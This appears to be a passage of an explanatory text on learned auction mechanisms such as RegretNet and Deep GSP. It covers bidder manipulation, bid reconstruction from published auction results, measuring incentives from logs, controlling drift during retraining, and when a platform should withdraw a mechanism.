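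Ride-hailing is an example outside auctions. *Driver Surge Pricing*, by Nikhil Garg and Hamid Nazerzadeh, analyses the practice of multiplying drivers' pay when demand is high. Doubling pay adds $40 to a $40 trip but only $5 to a $5 one, so a driver may earn more by refusing short trips and waiting for a long one. A bonus that depends less on the length of the trip reduces this incentive, and the analysis informed Uber's move to such a bonus. The example shows that participants can respond to a payment rule by choosing which work to accept, an option that a designer's simulation might leave out. However, the pay formula was written by people rather than by a learned designer, and the argument that it was flawed is mainly theoretical.

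Nobody appears to have published a case in which participants' manipulation caused a fully learned mechanism to fail in a live market. This is only weak reassurance, because few such mechanisms are known to be in use, companies have little reason to publicise failures, and successful manipulation of a reserve price would look like weak demand in the company's records.

### What the results reveal about rivals

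The usual training objective does not account for what the auction discloses. *Neural Auctions Compromise Bidder Information* (Stein, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) showed that an observer can often reconstruct the bids in a RegretNet auction from its published results.

The observer needs the trained network and the published allocations and payments. She starts with a random guess at the bids and uses gradient descent to adjust it until the network's output matches those results as closely as possible. The table gives the percentage of bids that this attack recovered to within 0.02, for values uniform on [0,1]. A random guess would be that close 4 per cent of the time.

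| Auction | RegretNet, outside observer | RegretNet, bidder who knows her own bids | Separate Myerson auctions, outside observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 77.9% | – | – |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 93.1% | 85.0% | 19.2% |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 78.3% | 82.6% | 22.8% |
| 2 bidders, 3 items | 25.7% | 91.4% | – |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | 53.5% | 83.0% | 22.8% |

A second-price auction mainly reveals the second-highest bid. RegretNet outputs many probabilities and payments that can all change slightly when any bid changes, so its output contains much more information about the bids. The attack assumes the observer sees the exact probabilities. An auction that announced only the winners and their payments would probably reveal less.

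Leaked bids also make small amounts of regret more dangerous. A bidder who knows nothing about her rivals' bids can rarely find the most profitable lie, but if past results reveal what they usually bid, she can come much closer to that lie in the next auction.

Stein and colleagues reduce the leak by adding random noise inside the network, just before it calculates the allocation probabilities. With two bidders and two items, this cut the recovery rate to around 10 per cent and cost just over 0.5 per cent of revenue. Making the attack no better than random guessing would cost about 20 per cent of revenue. Like low estimated regret, a low recovery rate is not a guarantee, because a better attack might recover more bids. The designer should measure regret again with the noise included.

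### Measuring incentives from live data

A platform can check whether bidders have an incentive to lie without knowing their true values. In 2019, Zhe Feng, Okke Schrijvers and Eric Sodomka proposed algorithms that treat the auction as a black box, try different bids and estimate regret with a margin of error. These algorithms require less knowledge of the mechanism than the offline searches developers use before launch, but every test in a live auction costs money.

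Yuan Deng and co-authors introduced a cheaper measure in 2020, and Deep GSP's developers used it. It asks how much a bidder would appear to gain if all her bids rose slightly. Let û(b) be her utility from bidding b if b were her true value, and let x(b) be her probability of winning. The score is

[E û((1 + α)v) − E û((1 − α)v)] / (2α × E[v x(v)])

for very small α, with logged bids standing in for values v. It equals 1 in a truthful auction and 0 in a first-price auction. For the surcharge auction it is 1 at β = 0.5, about 0.76 at β = 0.6 and 0 at β = 1. Deep GSP scored between 0.98 and 0.994 in auctions with a single advertising slot, and its developers did not measure it with several slots.

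This score misses manipulation of a learned reserve. For the buyer who halves her bids, the logs contain a posted price of 0.25 and bids uniform on [0,0.5], so the score is exactly 1. The platform can detect this manipulation by changing all of one buyer's logged bids, retraining the reserve on them, and then computing her utility. In the uniform example, raising her bids by 1 per cent also raises her future reserve by 1 per cent, which cancels much of the apparent gain.

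| Reserve | Score with the reserve held fixed | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned from this buyer's bids | 1 | 0.33 |
| Learned from 100 buyers' bids | 1 | 0.99 |

The lower score appears whether or not the buyer has started to lie, so the platform can run this test before launch. Deng and co-authors also defined a version of their measure for auctions that depend on past bids. The main drawback is repeated retraining, but a random sample of bidders would be enough to find a large problem.

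To detect manipulation, the platform needs a comparison group. It could tell some randomly chosen advertisers that their own bids will help set their reserves, and tell others that only rivals' bids will. A fall in demand should affect both groups, so if bids fall only in the first, those advertisers are probably responding to the retraining. Sales are another check, because an advertiser whose ads still produce as many sales per click has less reason to value a click at half its former price.

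### Retraining without changing the trade-off

A platform that updates its auction every 15 minutes makes 96 updates a day, too many for anyone to review each one. The objective can therefore drift through a series of changes that all look minor. For example, if each short training run reset RegretNet's multipliers, the run would end while the penalty on regret was still low.

Limits on change can also drift. Deep GSP's training includes a penalty if an advertiser's utility falls by more than a chosen fraction when the auction changes. In one offline test that switched the platform's goal from revenue to clicks, advertisers kept 64 per cent of their previous utility without a limit and 92 per cent with a 10 per cent limit. But the limit reduced the platform's improvement measure to 79 per cent of its value without one.

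Such a limit protects advertisers only if the point of comparison stays fixed. If the platform compared each new version with the one before it, ten successive cuts of 10 per cent would leave advertisers with 35 per cent of their original utility, and every update would pass. The platform should instead compare each new version with the one in use at launch, or with a later one that someone has explicitly approved.

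The platform should store the full objective with each version of the mechanism, including the multipliers, regret budget, units of value and weights on revenue, clicks and sales, and require approval for any change. Before an update goes live, the platform should score the old and new versions on the same bids, with the same weights and the same search for profitable lies. It should then repeat the comparison on a fixed set of older bids, because new bids may already reflect manipulation.

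### When to withdraw a mechanism

A platform can withdraw a learned mechanism quickly only if it has kept an alternative running. A simple choice is a truthful auction with a fixed reserve price, used for a small random share of advertisers. The platform should assign each advertiser to one mechanism rather than randomize individual auctions, because an advertiser who takes part in both might bid low in the simple auction to influence the learned one.

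The platform should withdraw a mechanism immediately, without further statistical tests, if a search finds a specific lie that puts regret well above the approved budget, because bidders may already be using it. It should do the same if an update has changed the objective without approval. In both cases, it should return to the last approved version and exclude the affected bids from future training.

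Lower revenue is harder to interpret. The platform should stop retraining and investigate if bids under the learned mechanism keep falling relative to the comparison group while sales per click hold steady. If the simple auction earns as much per advertiser over several retraining cycles, the platform has little reason to keep accepting the learned auction's regret and the information it leaks.
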